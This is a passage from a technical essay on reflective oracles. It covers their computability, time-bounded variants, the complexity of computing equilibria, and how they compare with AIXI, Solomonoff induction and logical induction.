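Under this condition, suppose T decides the halting problem with the limit-computable oracle O. If m halts, T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so O must answer 1 to the query about T on m at p = 1/2, and if m doesn't halt, O must answer 0. A single query to O thus determines, without randomness, whether m halts. By the limit lemma, a program that can decide halting can estimate anything limit-computable, including O's answers. So some program with access to O could estimate, without randomness, O's answer to a query about that program and then do the opposite, which is the same contradiction that ruled out computable reflective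 oracles.

The corollary rules out a single program T that decides the halting problem with every reflective oracle, but it would still hold if each oracle had its own such program. The proof shows more. It uses only one oracle, which can be any limit-computable one, so no limit-computable reflective oracle decides the halting problem with any program. This doesn't extend to all reflective oracles, because the oracle built around L does decide the halting problem and is therefore not limit-computable.

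The oracle built around L differs in how it completes programs that never halt. Leike and colleagues instead explain the corollary by saying that an oracle that sometimes randomises reveals too little information to decide halting. But the oracle built around L also has to randomise, for example about the self-contradicting program.

### As strong as a complete theory of arithmetic

If Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, is consistent, it leaves some sentences undecided. A program with any reflective oracle, including a limit-computable one, can extend it to a consistent theory that decides every sentence, using one query per sentence. Gödel and Rosser showed that no ordinary program can do this.

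The program goes through all sentences in order and keeps a list of those it has accepted. For the next sentence φ, it considers a program C that searches in parallel for a contradiction from the axioms and accepted sentences together with φ, and for one from the same axioms and sentences together with not-φ. C outputs 0 if it finds the first, outputs 1 if it finds the second, and otherwise runs forever. The main program asks the oracle about C at p = 1/2, accepts φ if the answer is 1, and accepts not-φ if it is 0.

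If the list is consistent so far, at most one of φ and not-φ can contradict it. When one does, C finds the contradiction, and the oracle must give the answer that avoids it. When neither does, both answers are safe, and the oracle may answer at random. The list therefore stays consistent forever, but two runs can produce different theories.

These theories can contain false sentences, which is why they don't decide the halting problem. If a program halts, the axioms of Peano arithmetic prove it, so every such theory contains the sentence that it halts. If a program never halts but the axioms cannot prove this, a theory may contain the false sentence that it halts. One example is the program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic.

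We can also state this ability in terms of sets. Recall that T_n runs the nth program on input n. The set of n for which T_n outputs 1 and the set for which it outputs 0 are *computably inseparable*, which means that no decidable set contains all of one and none of the other. If we ask a reflective oracle once about each T_n at p = 1/2 and record the answers, the numbers with answer 1 form a set that separates the two.

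*Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, a survey, calls an oracle PA if a program using it can extend any partial computable function with values 0 and 1 to a function defined everywhere. The survey notes that this is equivalent to having a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. It also notes that every oracle that can decide the halting problem is PA, but some PA oracles cannot decide it.

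In *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, SamEisenstat (2017) proved a version of the extension property for programs that use a reflective oracle. His method resembles the earlier one for sampling from a completion. The converted program halts with probability one, gives each of the outputs 0 and 1 at least as often as the original did, and makes two queries on average. The same conversion works for every reflective oracle. The post doesn't mention inseparable sets or arithmetic, but the separation of the T_n is a special case of its result.

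Coin flips cannot replace the oracle here. Suppose a coin-flipping program produced a separating set with positive probability. By a standard density theorem, it would succeed with probability above 90% after some finite sequence of initial flips. An ordinary program could then search the continuations of that sequence until at least 90% of them, by probability, had produced an answer for n, and take the majority answer. Fewer than 10% of the continuations can be wrong, so the majority would be right whenever T_n has an output. The two sets would then have a decidable separating set, which is impossible.

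### A reflective oracle with a low description

Wyeth and colleagues list the computability properties of reflective oracles as a topic for further work. Several classical theorems bear on it, but their paper doesn't apply them. The arguments in the rest of this subsection and the next are derived here from those theorems and the search construction.

A *chain* is a sequence of partially reflective tables at levels 1, 2, 3, … in which each table extends the one before. There are finitely many chains of each finite length, and a program can list them all. As shown earlier, every infinite chain converges to a reflective oracle, with an error of at most 2⁻ᵏ at level k, and rounding the answers of any reflective oracle gives an infinite chain. Each infinite chain therefore completely describes a reflective oracle, and every reflective oracle has such a description.

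Sets like this, where a program can recognise in finite time that a candidate has failed, are called *effectively closed*. *Independence, Relative Randomness, and PA Degrees* (2012) also characterises the PA oracles as those that can compute a member of every non-empty effectively closed set of infinite 0/1 sequences. Chains can be coded as such sequences, so every PA oracle can compute a description of some reflective oracle. Conversely, every description of a reflective oracle is PA, because a program can use it to separate the T_n. Describing some reflective oracle is therefore exactly as hard as completing arithmetic.

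Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that every non-empty effectively closed set of this kind has a *low* member. This is their low basis theorem. A sequence is low if a halting oracle for ordinary programs can also decide which programs halt when they are allowed to consult the sequence. For chains, the proof runs as follows:

1. Take the first program that consults a chain, and remove every finite chain with which it has already halted.
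2. Ask the halting oracle whether the remaining tree still has chains of every length. This is a halting question, because a program that looks for a length with no chains stops exactly if there is one.
3. If the tree still has chains of every length, keep it as it is. The program will then never halt with any infinite chain in it. If not, restore the removed chains. The program then halts with every infinite chain in the tree.
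4. Repeat this with the next program, starting from the tree that is left.

Each step leaves a tree with an infinite chain, and each level has finitely many tables, so at least one infinite chain remains after all the steps. The halting oracle has then determined whether each program halts with this chain.

Such a chain describes a limit-computable reflective oracle O. A program that can consult the chain can confirm in finite time that one move is strictly better than another, so a halting oracle can decide whether it is. The deterministic strategy that always takes the first of several tied moves is therefore limit-computable. As noted earlier, such a strategy is typically outside the oracle's own class.

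The search of Leike and colleagues converges to a chain that is not low. Its settled tables are enough to decide the halting problem, even though the oracle they describe is not. For any program m, let D be a program that runs m and, if m halts after t steps, looks up the query "does D output 1 with probability above 1/2?" in the search's table at stage t. D uses the first level, starting from level 2, that includes this query. If the entry is at least 1/2, D outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1.

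Given the settled chain, we can run the search until its tables match the settled ones up to the level that D uses. The search keeps those tables from then on, and the entry about D is within 1/4 of its limit. If m halted after this stage, D would do the opposite of what the entry indicates. The entry would then have to converge to 0 if it is at least 1/2, or to 1 if it is below 1/2, which is impossible. So if m has not halted by this stage, it never will.

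### Measures available under every oracle

Wyeth and colleagues end their paper by asking whether the classes of all reflective oracles share any measures besides the estimable ones. Another theorem of Jockusch and Soare, on *cone avoidance*, indicates that there are none. By this theorem, for any uncomputable set *A*, every non-empty effectively closed set of this kind has a member from which no program can compute *A*.

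The easier case is a single program that estimates a measure ν from every description of every reflective oracle. We could then estimate ν without an oracle. To find ν(x), we would list longer and longer chains, run the program on each with a target precision of 0.01, and stop once all the chains of some length give answers within 0.02 of each other. We would always stop eventually, because chains that give wrong answers turn out to be dead ends and disappear from the list. At least one remaining chain has an infinite continuation, so its answer is within 0.01 of ν(x) and every other answer is within 0.03. The same method works for any other precision.

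This also gives a second proof of the halting corollary. If a single program that always halts decided the halting problem with every reflective oracle, all the oracles would agree on the query about that program, so we could decide the halting problem by waiting for the tables to agree.

The harder case is that each oracle might have its own program for ν. Here we can adapt the proof of the cone avoidance theorem. Suppose ν is not estimable. Go through the programs that might estimate it from a chain, and for each one reduce the tree so that the program fails:

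- If there is an infinite chain with which the program never answers some request, keep only the chains with which it doesn't answer that request.
- If there is an infinite chain with which the program gives a wrong answer, keep only the chains that begin with the same tables, as far as the program consulted them.

If neither step were possible, the program would answer every request correctly given any remaining infinite chain. The waiting method would then estimate ν, contrary to the assumption. So one of the two steps is always possible, and some infinite chain remains after all of them. No program can estimate ν from this chain.

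The chain describes a reflective oracle O. If ν were in the class of O, it would be the completion of some program, and we could find its probabilities from the chain by binary search. So ν is not in the class, and the measures in every reflective oracle's class are exactly the estimable ones. This answers the question for measures as Wyeth and colleagues use the term, which requires ν(x) to be estimable but not the conditional probabilities after impossible histories.

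### Why no single set matches an oracle

The low chain and the settled chain of the search show that descriptions can contain more information than the oracle they describe. Joseph Miller's *continuous degrees*, introduced in 2004, are the right framework for seeking a description with no extra information. They compare objects that have many descriptions, such as continuous functions or sequences of real numbers. One object is reducible to another if a single program converts every description of the second into a description of the first. Miller showed that some objects are not equivalent to any set of whole numbers, so they have no easiest description.

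No set is equivalent to a reflective oracle O. If a set X were equivalent to O, X could be computed from every description of O, and a description of O could be computed from X. A program with access to O can produce a description of O by using binary search, for each query, to find the output probability of the program that makes that query and returns O's answer. This description may vary from run to run, but the program could compute the same X from it every time. It could then use X to compute a fixed estimate of O's answer about the program itself and do the opposite, which is a contradiction.

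Kusum compares predictors the way Miller compares objects, and constructs a dominant mixture from which every measure in the oracle's class can be computed. The construction changes an existing dominant mixture only after histories that consist of some number of 1s followed by a single 0. Each such history encodes a program and an input. If the completion of that program outputs 1 with probability q on that input, the new predictor assigns probability 1/3 + q/3 to the next bit being 1. Multiplying this probability by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers q. Any sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the change lowers the probability of a string by at most a factor of three.

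For each query, this predictor stores the probabilities of a program that makes the query and repeats the oracle's answer. Its forecasts therefore determine all of the oracle's answers, and the predictor is equivalent to the oracle in Miller's sense.

Levin's *neutral measures* are closely related to reflective oracles. *Turing Degrees and Randomness for Continuous Measures* (2019) describes a neutral measure as a single measure relative to which every sequence is random. As with reflective oracles, the proof that neutral measures exist is a fixed-point argument. It uses Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial relative of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. *Independence, Relative Randomness, and PA Degrees* reports that a program can compute a description of a neutral measure from any PA oracle. Every description of a reflective oracle is PA, and is therefore enough to compute a neutral measure.

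### Comparison with Solomonoff induction and AIXI

With a limit-computable reflective oracle, the dominant mixture's predictions are at the same level of computability as Solomonoff's. The mixture is also at least as good a predictor, up to a constant factor. If we replace the weighted sum of strategies in the self-referential program Q with Solomonoff's mixture M, the same induction as before shows that the completion of Q gives every string at least its probability under M. Since this completion is in the oracle's class, the dominant mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its probability under M.

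The levels differ when the reasoner has to act. Leike and colleagues contrast their optimal strategies with a 2015 result by Leike and Hutter, according to which exactly optimal strategies for semicomputable environments, the kind AIXI considers, are not in general limit-computable. With the bounds given earlier, this leads to the following comparison:

| Reasoner | Strategy within ε of optimal | Exactly optimal strategy |
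|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that always responds | Computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI | Limit-computable | Δ₃, not limit-computable |
| Bayesian with a limit-computable reflective oracle | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |

AIXI's difficulty again comes from ties, because even a halting oracle cannot confirm that two of AIXI's moves have equal values. The one-query rule doesn't need to detect ties. Under it, each move's probability is one of the reflective oracle's answer probabilities, or a product of several, and these are limit-computable.

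## Finite approximations and time-bounded reflective oracles

Limit-computable strategies are available to a program that can run forever, but real players have to move after a finite time. It therefore matters what they have if they stop the search for an oracle early, and how much computation it takes to get that far.

### What "computationally approximated" means

Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical, but they claim that programs can approximate it arbitrarily closely and suggest that this could lead to practical methods. Stopping the search at any point leaves a finite table of answers. If the search runs for long enough, the table's answers to any given queries will be as close to the oracle's as desired. Wyeth and colleagues define this kind of approximation as having "arbitrary but unknown precision".

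No program can calculate, for each query and each margin of error, a stage after which the search's answer stays within that margin, because the oracle's answers would then be estimable, which is impossible. The search's settled tables are enough to decide the halting problem, so no computable function of k bounds the number of stages before level k stops changing.

But a table can be useful without being close to the oracle the search eventually reaches. Suppose a table passes the test at level k, and a program always finishes within k steps, asks at most B queries per run, and asks only queries in the table. In the test, each query ends the run early with probability at most 2 · 2⁻ᵏ, so the test underestimates the probability of each output by at most 2B · 2⁻ᵏ. If the program's true probability of outputting 1 with the table as its oracle differs from p by more than this, the table's answer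 at p must be correct. For k = 50 and B = 5, the error is below 10⁻¹⁴.

A program can find such a table for any k, because there are finitely many candidates and at least one passes. The table's answers are nearly consistent for all the short-running programs in it, but it is impossible to know whether they will still hold when longer-running programs are included.

### The size of the search

The number of possible tables, (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ at level k, grows very quickly:

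| Level k | Tables |
|---|---|
| 3 | 729 |
| 4 | 83,521 |
| 5 | 39,135,393 |
| 10 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A computer that tested a trillion tables per second would need about 40 billion years to test every table at level 10. The actual search doesn't visit every table. Each table at level 9 has at most 3⁹ × 1,025 (about 20 million) extensions, since each old entry can take at most three new values and the new entry can take any of 1,025. A search that rarely has to backtrack would therefore reach level 10 fairly quickly.

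Level 10 covers only ten queries, though, and programs that run for ten steps. Thirty bits is very little room for a program, an input and a value of p, but if the numbering lists queries from short to long, a 30-bit query comes after about a billion shorter ones. The number of tables at the first level that covers it has more than 10¹⁷ digits.

### Two players running the same search

The search is deterministic, so two players who run the same search will converge to the same oracle. This makes the assumption of a shared oracle somewhat easier to satisfy, since the players only need to agree on a short program instead of an infinite table. They must agree on every detail of the program, including the order in which it lists the queries.

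Suppose two drivers, C and D, meet at a crossing, and each wants to go if and only if the other stops. Each driver's program queries the oracle about whether the other goes with probability above 1/2, then stops if the answer is yes and goes if it is no. There are three consistent outcomes: C goes and D stops, D goes and C stops, or each goes with probability 1/2.

Suppose the search tries small values first, and tries all possibilities for later queries before it changes an earlier one. If the query about C comes first in the list, the search gives it the answer 0, and the query about D must then have the answer 1, so C stops and D goes. If the query about D comes first, the roles are reversed. Two drivers whose searches differ only in this order may each expect the other to stop, so both go and they crash.

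They may also crash if they run the same search but stop it too early. Suppose both queries are in the table at level 4, but the programs need six steps to finish. At levels 4 and 5, the test doesn't restrict either entry, so the search leaves both at 0. Each driver then predicts from the table that the other won't go, so both go.

### Is convergence the right standard?

Researchers have disagreed about whether it matters that an idealised reasoner has a convergent approximation. Those who favour this standard argue that theories of ideal reasoning are supposed to yield insights for real algorithms. One can study such reasoners at many levels, from programs that run in polynomial time, through programs that halt with an answer, to ideals far up the arithmetical hierarchy. An approach that looks promising at one level may be impossible at another. Supporters see convergence as a natural standard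 because stricter computability requirements rule out a lot, while reasoners without convergent approximations are hard to connect with reality.

The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no convergent approximation, so it was unclear whether they could be approximated. It also seemed doubtful that an agent like AIXI could be approximated even if the oracle could. Leike and colleagues resolved both doubts.

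One objection to this standard is that convergence isn't very special. A program that converges gives the right answer for every large enough input number, but nobody knows how large is enough. One level further up, a program needs two large enough numbers, and how large the second has to be depends on the first. Both programs give wrong answers for small numbers without warning, so they seem more similar to each other than to a program that halts with the right answer. For someone who has to act, this objection seems right, as the example of the drivers shows. Requiring convergence does at least rule out ideals that no single sequence of guesses can approach, such as exactly optimal AIXI.

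Another reply is that reflective oracles are part of a model in which perfect Bayesian agents reason about each other, and were never meant to be computed. The hope is that the model will help us understand real agents, who are uncertain about the consequences of what they know and would not predict each other by working out an oracle first. If that is the model's purpose, the computability of the oracle matters less than whether conclusions from the model carry over to such agents.

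More recent papers mostly treat convergence as an advantage. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include programs with a reflective oracle, has a "stochastic anytime algorithm", which suggests a way to approximate AIXI effectively. By comparison, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that nearly optimal AIXI is limit-computable but not lower semicomputable, so its approximations don't provide reliable lower bounds. Reflective AIXI's approximations don't provide error bounds either, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* identifies unbounded use of computation as reflective AIXI's main serious limitation. Wyeth and colleagues say only that limit-computability makes it "at least distantly plausible" that human beliefs have the grain of truth property.

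### Matching pennies as a finite system

If only finitely many queries matter, a search may be unnecessary. In one round of matching pennies, for example, the one-query rule makes both players play heads half the time. The player who wants the coins to match asks whether the other's program outputs 1 (heads) with probability above 1/2, and outputs the answer. The other player asks the same question about the first player's program and outputs the opposite.

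Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to his query, and b the probability that it answers 1 to hers. He then plays heads with probability a, and she plays heads with probability 1 − b. The reflection conditions for the two queries are:

- If b < 1/2, then a = 1.
- If b > 1/2, then a = 0.
- If a > 1/2, then b = 1.
- If a < 1/2, then b = 0.

Only a = b = 1/2 meets all four conditions, because any other value of either number leads to a contradiction.

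Changing the payoffs only changes the thresholds. Suppose he wins three times as much when both coins show heads as when both show tails. He should now play heads if she plays heads with probability above 1/4, so his program uses p = 1/4 in its query. The same reasoning gives a = 1/2 and b = 3/4. She plays heads a quarter of the time and he still plays heads half the time, which is the Nash equilibrium of the new game.

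Rounding does little harm here. For the original game at level 6, the search's test accepts 31/64, 32/64 and 33/64 for each of a and b, which gives nine tables. With any of these tables, neither player could raise their probability of winning by more than about 1/60 by playing differently. A finite table therefore solves the game in the sense that it puts the players in an approximate equilibrium.

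### Why a time limit on each query fails

A finite system like this exists whenever programs' running time and query length are limited. A time-bounded reflective oracle only has to be right about programs that stay within such limits, but the limits have to be chosen carefully.

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a self-described very preliminary forum post, starts with the obvious approach, in which each query includes a number n and the oracle must be right about the program if it runs for at most some polynomial number of steps in n, such as n². This limit doesn't rule out long computations, because a program can choose a larger n for its own queries.

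Let A be any program without input, and let E be the following program, which takes a number n:

1. Run A for n steps. If A halts, output its result.
2. Otherwise, ask the oracle whether E outputs 1 when given the number 2ⁿ, and repeat the answer.

E can simulate n steps of A in roughly n log n steps and write down 2ⁿ in about n steps. E therefore stays within a polynomial limit, and the oracle has to be right about it for every n. If E starts with n = 10, its query concerns a run with n = 1,024, whose query concerns a run with n = 2¹⁰²⁴, more than 10³⁰⁸. If A ever halts, one of these runs will find its output. The oracle must be right about that run, and hence also about the run before it, and so on back to the first.

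The oracle would therefore give the correct output of every program that outputs 0 or 1, and some answer for every program that runs forever. Ordinary reflective oracles are uncomputable because they must do the same, so the limit on each query does not make the oracle computable.

### Limiting nested calls

The post repairs this by preventing a program from giving the programs it asks about more time than it has itself. If a program has the number n, its queries can only use numbers up to n, and the same rule applies to queries made by the programs it asks about. For a fixed number C, the post defines a *C-reflective oracle* as one that correctly answers every query about a probabilistic program that halts with probability one within C steps when run with that same oracle. The limit of C steps also bounds the length of queries, because a program needs at least one step to write each symbol.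 The oracle may give any answer about programs that exceed the limit.

For a function f, the post then considers the class of problems that a program with an f(n)-reflective oracle can solve within f(n) steps on inputs of length n. It gives two theorems about the size of this class, both up to a constant factor in the time limits.

The first theorem is that the class includes every problem that an ordinary program can solve using f(n) cells of memory. With 100 bits of memory, such a program could run for about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, steps before it had to stop or repeat a state. The proof divides this computation among a chain of programs. Each one takes a state of the computation, advances it by a few steps, asks the oracle what the next program would output from the resulting state, and outputs the answer. The last program finishes the computation and outputs the result.

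Each program in the chain does little more than write down one state, which takes time proportional to f(n), so all of them stay within the limit. The oracle must be right about the last program, and therefore about the one before it, and so on. The post compares this to many people who each do a little work on a sheet of paper and pass it on. The limit applies to each program separately, not to the length of the chain, so the chain can carry out a longer computation than any one program could within the limit.

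A slightly inaccurate oracle would still have this power. Every program in the chain outputs 0 or 1 with certainty and uses p = 1/2, so an oracle that could be wrong only when p is within 0.1 of the true probability would still be right at every step.

The second theorem is that the class includes every problem that a *nondeterministic* program can solve in f(n) steps. Such a program accepts an input if at least one sequence of guesses leads it to accept. The oracle can solve such a problem with one query about a program that makes its guesses by flipping coins and outputs 1 if it accepts. If the program flips 20 coins, a single successful sequence gives it a probability of 1/1,048,576 of outputting 1, so a query with p = 1/2,097,152 shows whether any sequence succeeds.

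The second theorem follows from the first, at least for functions f that are easy to compute, because a program can try all sequences of guesses in turn, reusing the same memory. But the second theorem needs only one query, whereas the chain may be extremely long.

### Existence and an upper bound

One commenter on the post found the proof of the first theorem unclear, thought the argument for the existence of these oracles was probably correct but not rigorous, and asked for an upper bound on their power. Another asked for clear formal statements of the definitions and theorems.

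The post's brief argument for existence is that there are only finitely many queries within the limit, so a chain of programs that query each other must either exceed the limit, after which any answer is allowed, or form a finite system, which has an equilibrium. We can turn this into a proof using Fallenstein and colleagues' construction for finite sets of queries, if we again make every program output 0 when it runs out of time, here after C steps. Each modified program makes at most C queries, each at most C bits long. There are fewer than 2ᶜ⁺¹ such queries, so the resulting game has fewer than 2ᶜ⁺¹ · (2C + 1) players, and any of its equilibria gives reflective answers. The modification doesn't affect programs that halt within C steps, so the answers about them are correct. For C = 20, this bound is about 86 million players.

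There is also a crude upper bound. The probability that a program outputs 1 within C steps is a sum of products of the oracle's answer probabilities, so the reflection conditions are a finite system of polynomial inequalities in fewer than 2ᶜ⁺¹ unknowns. John Canny proved in 1988 that a program can decide whether such a system has a solution using memory polynomial in the size of the system. We can add the inequality that a given program with the oracle outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. Therefore, if a program solves a problem in f(n) steps with every f(n)-reflective oracle, an ordinary program can solve it with memory exponential in f(n). The first theorem gives a lower bound of f(n) memory, so a large gap remains.

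### What a bounded oracle leaves out

The post suggests that time-bounded oracles could probably provide a reflective version of AIXItl, but doesn't construct one. AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, considers only programs of length at most l that take at most t steps per move. It needs about t · 2ˡ steps per move itself, so it cannot be one of the programs it considers. With a suitable time-bounded oracle, a reasoner could query the oracle about those programs instead of running them, and might itself fit within the limits. The later section on inductors combined with reflective oracles covers induction with a bounded oracle.

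Even if this works, the class of strategies cannot contain every computable strategy. A C-reflective oracle is computable, so a program with enough time can evade any player who relies on it. The grain of truth property then holds only among players with similar limits. This may be reasonable for people modelling each other, but the players must agree on both the limit and the oracle.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

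The naive search is extremely slow, but a better algorithm may exist. Reflective oracles yield Nash equilibria, so any method of computing their answers can also be used to compute equilibria. Complexity theorists have studied how hard that is.

In a game where two players each have n possible moves, each player's program can compare its moves in turn with n − 1 queries. Each comparison only requires sampling the opponent's move. These programs all run in polynomial time, so an oracle with a polynomial time limit covers them. Any reflective answers to their queries give an equilibrium, and binary search can then quickly recover the probability of each move.

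Finding an equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes PPAD roughly as the class of search problems that are guaranteed to have a solution for the same combinatorial reason that every game has an equilibrium. A standard example has an enormous number of points joined into directed lines, a rule that gives the neighbours of any point, and one starting point. The line from that point must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that works for every such collection of points.

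Finding an equilibrium can't be NP-complete, because NP consists of yes-or-no questions and the answer to whether a game has an equilibrium is always yes. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues that if the theorem that equilibria exist is relevant to debates about markets, then so is the theorem that they are hard to find. The same could be said of reflective oracles as a model of how people reason about each other.

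*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts how Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the result for games with four or more players, two other proofs soon extended it to three players, and Chen and Deng then extended it to two. The first proof allowed exponentially small errors because exact equilibria can involve irrational probabilities. Matching pennies is an exception because it is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and linear programming finds equilibria of such games quickly.

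Computing a time-bounded reflective oracle is at least as hard as finding equilibria to a given precision, but PPAD understates the difficulty if the oracle must cover every program within the time limit. The theorem about memory shows that an oracle with a polynomial time limit can solve any problem solvable with polynomial memory. These problems include finding such equilibria, since a program can try all the rounded strategies one after another.

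The complexity class PPAD better describes the difficulty of answering only a given list of queries about short programs. Allowing the oracle a small tolerance ε helps here. The oracle answers 1 with probability 0 if the program's probability of outputting 1 is below p − ε, where p is the query's threshold, and with probability 1 if it is above p + ε. Between these bounds, the probability of answering 1 rises linearly. The revised answers then depend continuously on the old ones, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is simpler than Kakutani's, guarantees that consistent answers exist.

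For example, recall the program R, which asks twice whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1. An exact oracle must answer 1 with probability 1/√2, or about 0.707. With a tolerance of 0.01, the probability a must satisfy

a = 1/2 + (1/2 − a²) / 0.02,

which gives a ≈ 0.704. R then outputs 1 with probability 0.504, well within the tolerance.

Finding approximate fixed points of this kind is a standard PPAD problem. The proof for games with four players starts from a discrete version of it and encodes the fixed points as equilibria. So if the list is written out in full and each program's runs are few enough to tabulate, finding approximately reflective answers is about as hard as finding an approximate equilibrium. The answers for the two drivers and for matching pennies are easy to find by hand, but no known method stays fast on all lists as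 they grow.

Allowing larger errors helps only to a limited extent. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with n moves each remains PPAD-complete even if the error can be as large as one divided by a polynomial in n. For a fixed error such as 1%, an algorithm can find one in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Rubinstein showed that, under suitable complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm exists if the fixed error is small enough.

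## Logical induction and bounded rational inductive agents

A time-bounded oracle must be consistent about every program within its limits before any player can use it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) requires less, since its reasoner may start with poor beliefs about what programs do as long as it improves them with more computation. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a similar requirement for an agent's choices. Ordinary programs can meet both requirements.

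### Prices for sentences

Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about calculations. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2. Game players face the same difficulty when an opponent's move is the output of a program they have no time to run.

A logical inductor is a program that each day assigns a price between 0 and 1 to every sentence of a formal language. Each price is for a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. A *deductive process* supplies a growing list of proven sentences. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

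The prices must be ones that no *trader* can exploit. A trader is a program that buys and sells shares each day in amounts that depend on the prices so far. It must compute its trades for day n in time polynomial in n, and the amounts must vary continuously with the prices.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed bound but its possible gains have no limit. Its gains and losses on a given day are calculated by valuing its holdings under every assignment of truth values consistent with the sentences proven so far. Suppose a share of 1 + 1 = 2 always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader may have lost 50 cents per share. From then on, every share is worth $1, and the trader's gains grow by 50 cents a day without limit.

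Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but don't prove or disprove either one. A trader buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents each and ten of the second at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process lists the proof, the shares are worth at least $10 whichever sentence is true.

A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the shorter conference version, calls this a partial solution.

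The definition does not explicitly require learning, but it implies it. The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices form a probability distribution over the complete, consistent extensions of the axioms. No program can accurately estimate these limits, because rounding the estimates to 0 or 1 would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

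The inductor also learns patterns faster than the deductive process can confirm them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run. For each n, the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and running the program proves it. The price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, even if the proof appears only thousands of days later. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying the underpriced sentences and profit when the proofs appear. Similarly, if no polynomial-time method predicts the digits of π better than chance, the price on day n of "the nth digit of π is a 7" tends to 0.1.

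### A finite fixed point every day

The traders' orders depend on the day's prices, and the prices must leave the traders no profit. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this circular problem separately for each day.

A single trader's orders on a given day concern finitely many sentences. For any set of prices, adding to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices (counting sales as negative) and cutting the result off at 0 and 1 gives an adjusted set. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, so does the adjusted set, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At these prices the trader buys shares in a sentence only if they cost $1 and sells them only if they cost nothing, so it cannot gain, whichever sentences are true.

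A program can approximate such prices by brute force. It lists all sets of rational prices and stops at the first set that limits the trader's gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under every assignment of truth values. Prices close enough to the fixed point pass this test, so the search always ends. Over all days, the trader gains less than $1.

To deal with all polynomial-time traders, the algorithm merges them into one. It numbers the traders and makes a version of each for every whole-dollar budget b, scaling down its orders so that it never loses more than $b. The merged trader adds up all these orders, giving trader k with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Later traders join only on later days, so each day's sum can be computed in finite time. The merged trader can lose at most $2. If any trader exploited the market, its weighted gains would outweigh this loss and the merged trader would also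 gain without limit. Since the merged trader gains less than $1, no trader exploits the market.

The fixed point that defines a reflective oracle covers infinitely many queries at once, and any answer may depend on any other. The search for it has to backtrack whenever a longer-running program contradicts an earlier table of answers. A logical inductor, by contrast, never revises past prices. On day n, it only has to balance that day's orders, which concern finitely many sentences, and it may leave a small error.

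A reflective oracle's answer must fit what the program really does, whereas a logical inductor only has to set prices that no trader can profit from in the long run. An inductor may therefore be wrong about any particular program for a long time, which is why the proof that no reflective oracle is computable does not apply to inductors.

### A sentence about its own price

For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 1/2". Gödel's diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what the recursion theorem does for programs, guarantees that χₙ exists. If its price on day n is 0.3, χₙ is true and was underpriced, and if its price is 0.7, χₙ is false and was overpriced.

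Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n tends to 1/2. To see why, suppose instead that the price is below 0.49 on infinitely many days. Consider a trader that buys nothing at prices of 0.495 or more, one share at 0.49 or less, and a fraction of a share in between, so that its orders are continuous. Whenever it buys, the price is below 1/2, so χₙ is true and the trader has paid at most 49.5 cents per share for shares worth $1 each.

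The trader must also keep its risk bounded. The market's prices are computable, so the deductive process eventually settles every χₙ. The trader can therefore keep buying without ever holding more than one share in total of sentences that it doesn't yet know to be settled. Its possible loss stays below 50 cents, but its gains have no limit, which contradicts the definition of a logical inductor. If the price is above 0.51 on infinitely many days, a trader that sells leads to the same contradiction. The argument works for any positive distance from 1/2.

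The daily search brings the price of χₙ close to 1/2. Suppose the merged trader orders 10 × (1/2 − v) shares of χₙ at price v, so that it buys one share at 0.4 and sells one at 0.6. The adjustment leaves the price unchanged only at v = 1/2. On day 10 the search accepts a price if the trader could gain at most 2⁻¹⁰ dollars, about a tenth of a cent, so the price it finds is within 0.0002 of 1/2. The order in which the search lists its candidates determines whether that price is slightly below 1/2, which makes χₙ true.

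Without the continuity requirement, a trader could buy one share at any price below 1/2 and sell one at any other price, so no price would balance the market. Similarly, neither 0 nor 1 is a consistent oracle answer for the self-contradicting program. The reflective oracle avoids this problem by randomising at the threshold. The inductor is deterministic and avoids it because continuity prevents traders from changing their orders abruptly in response to arbitrarily small price differences.

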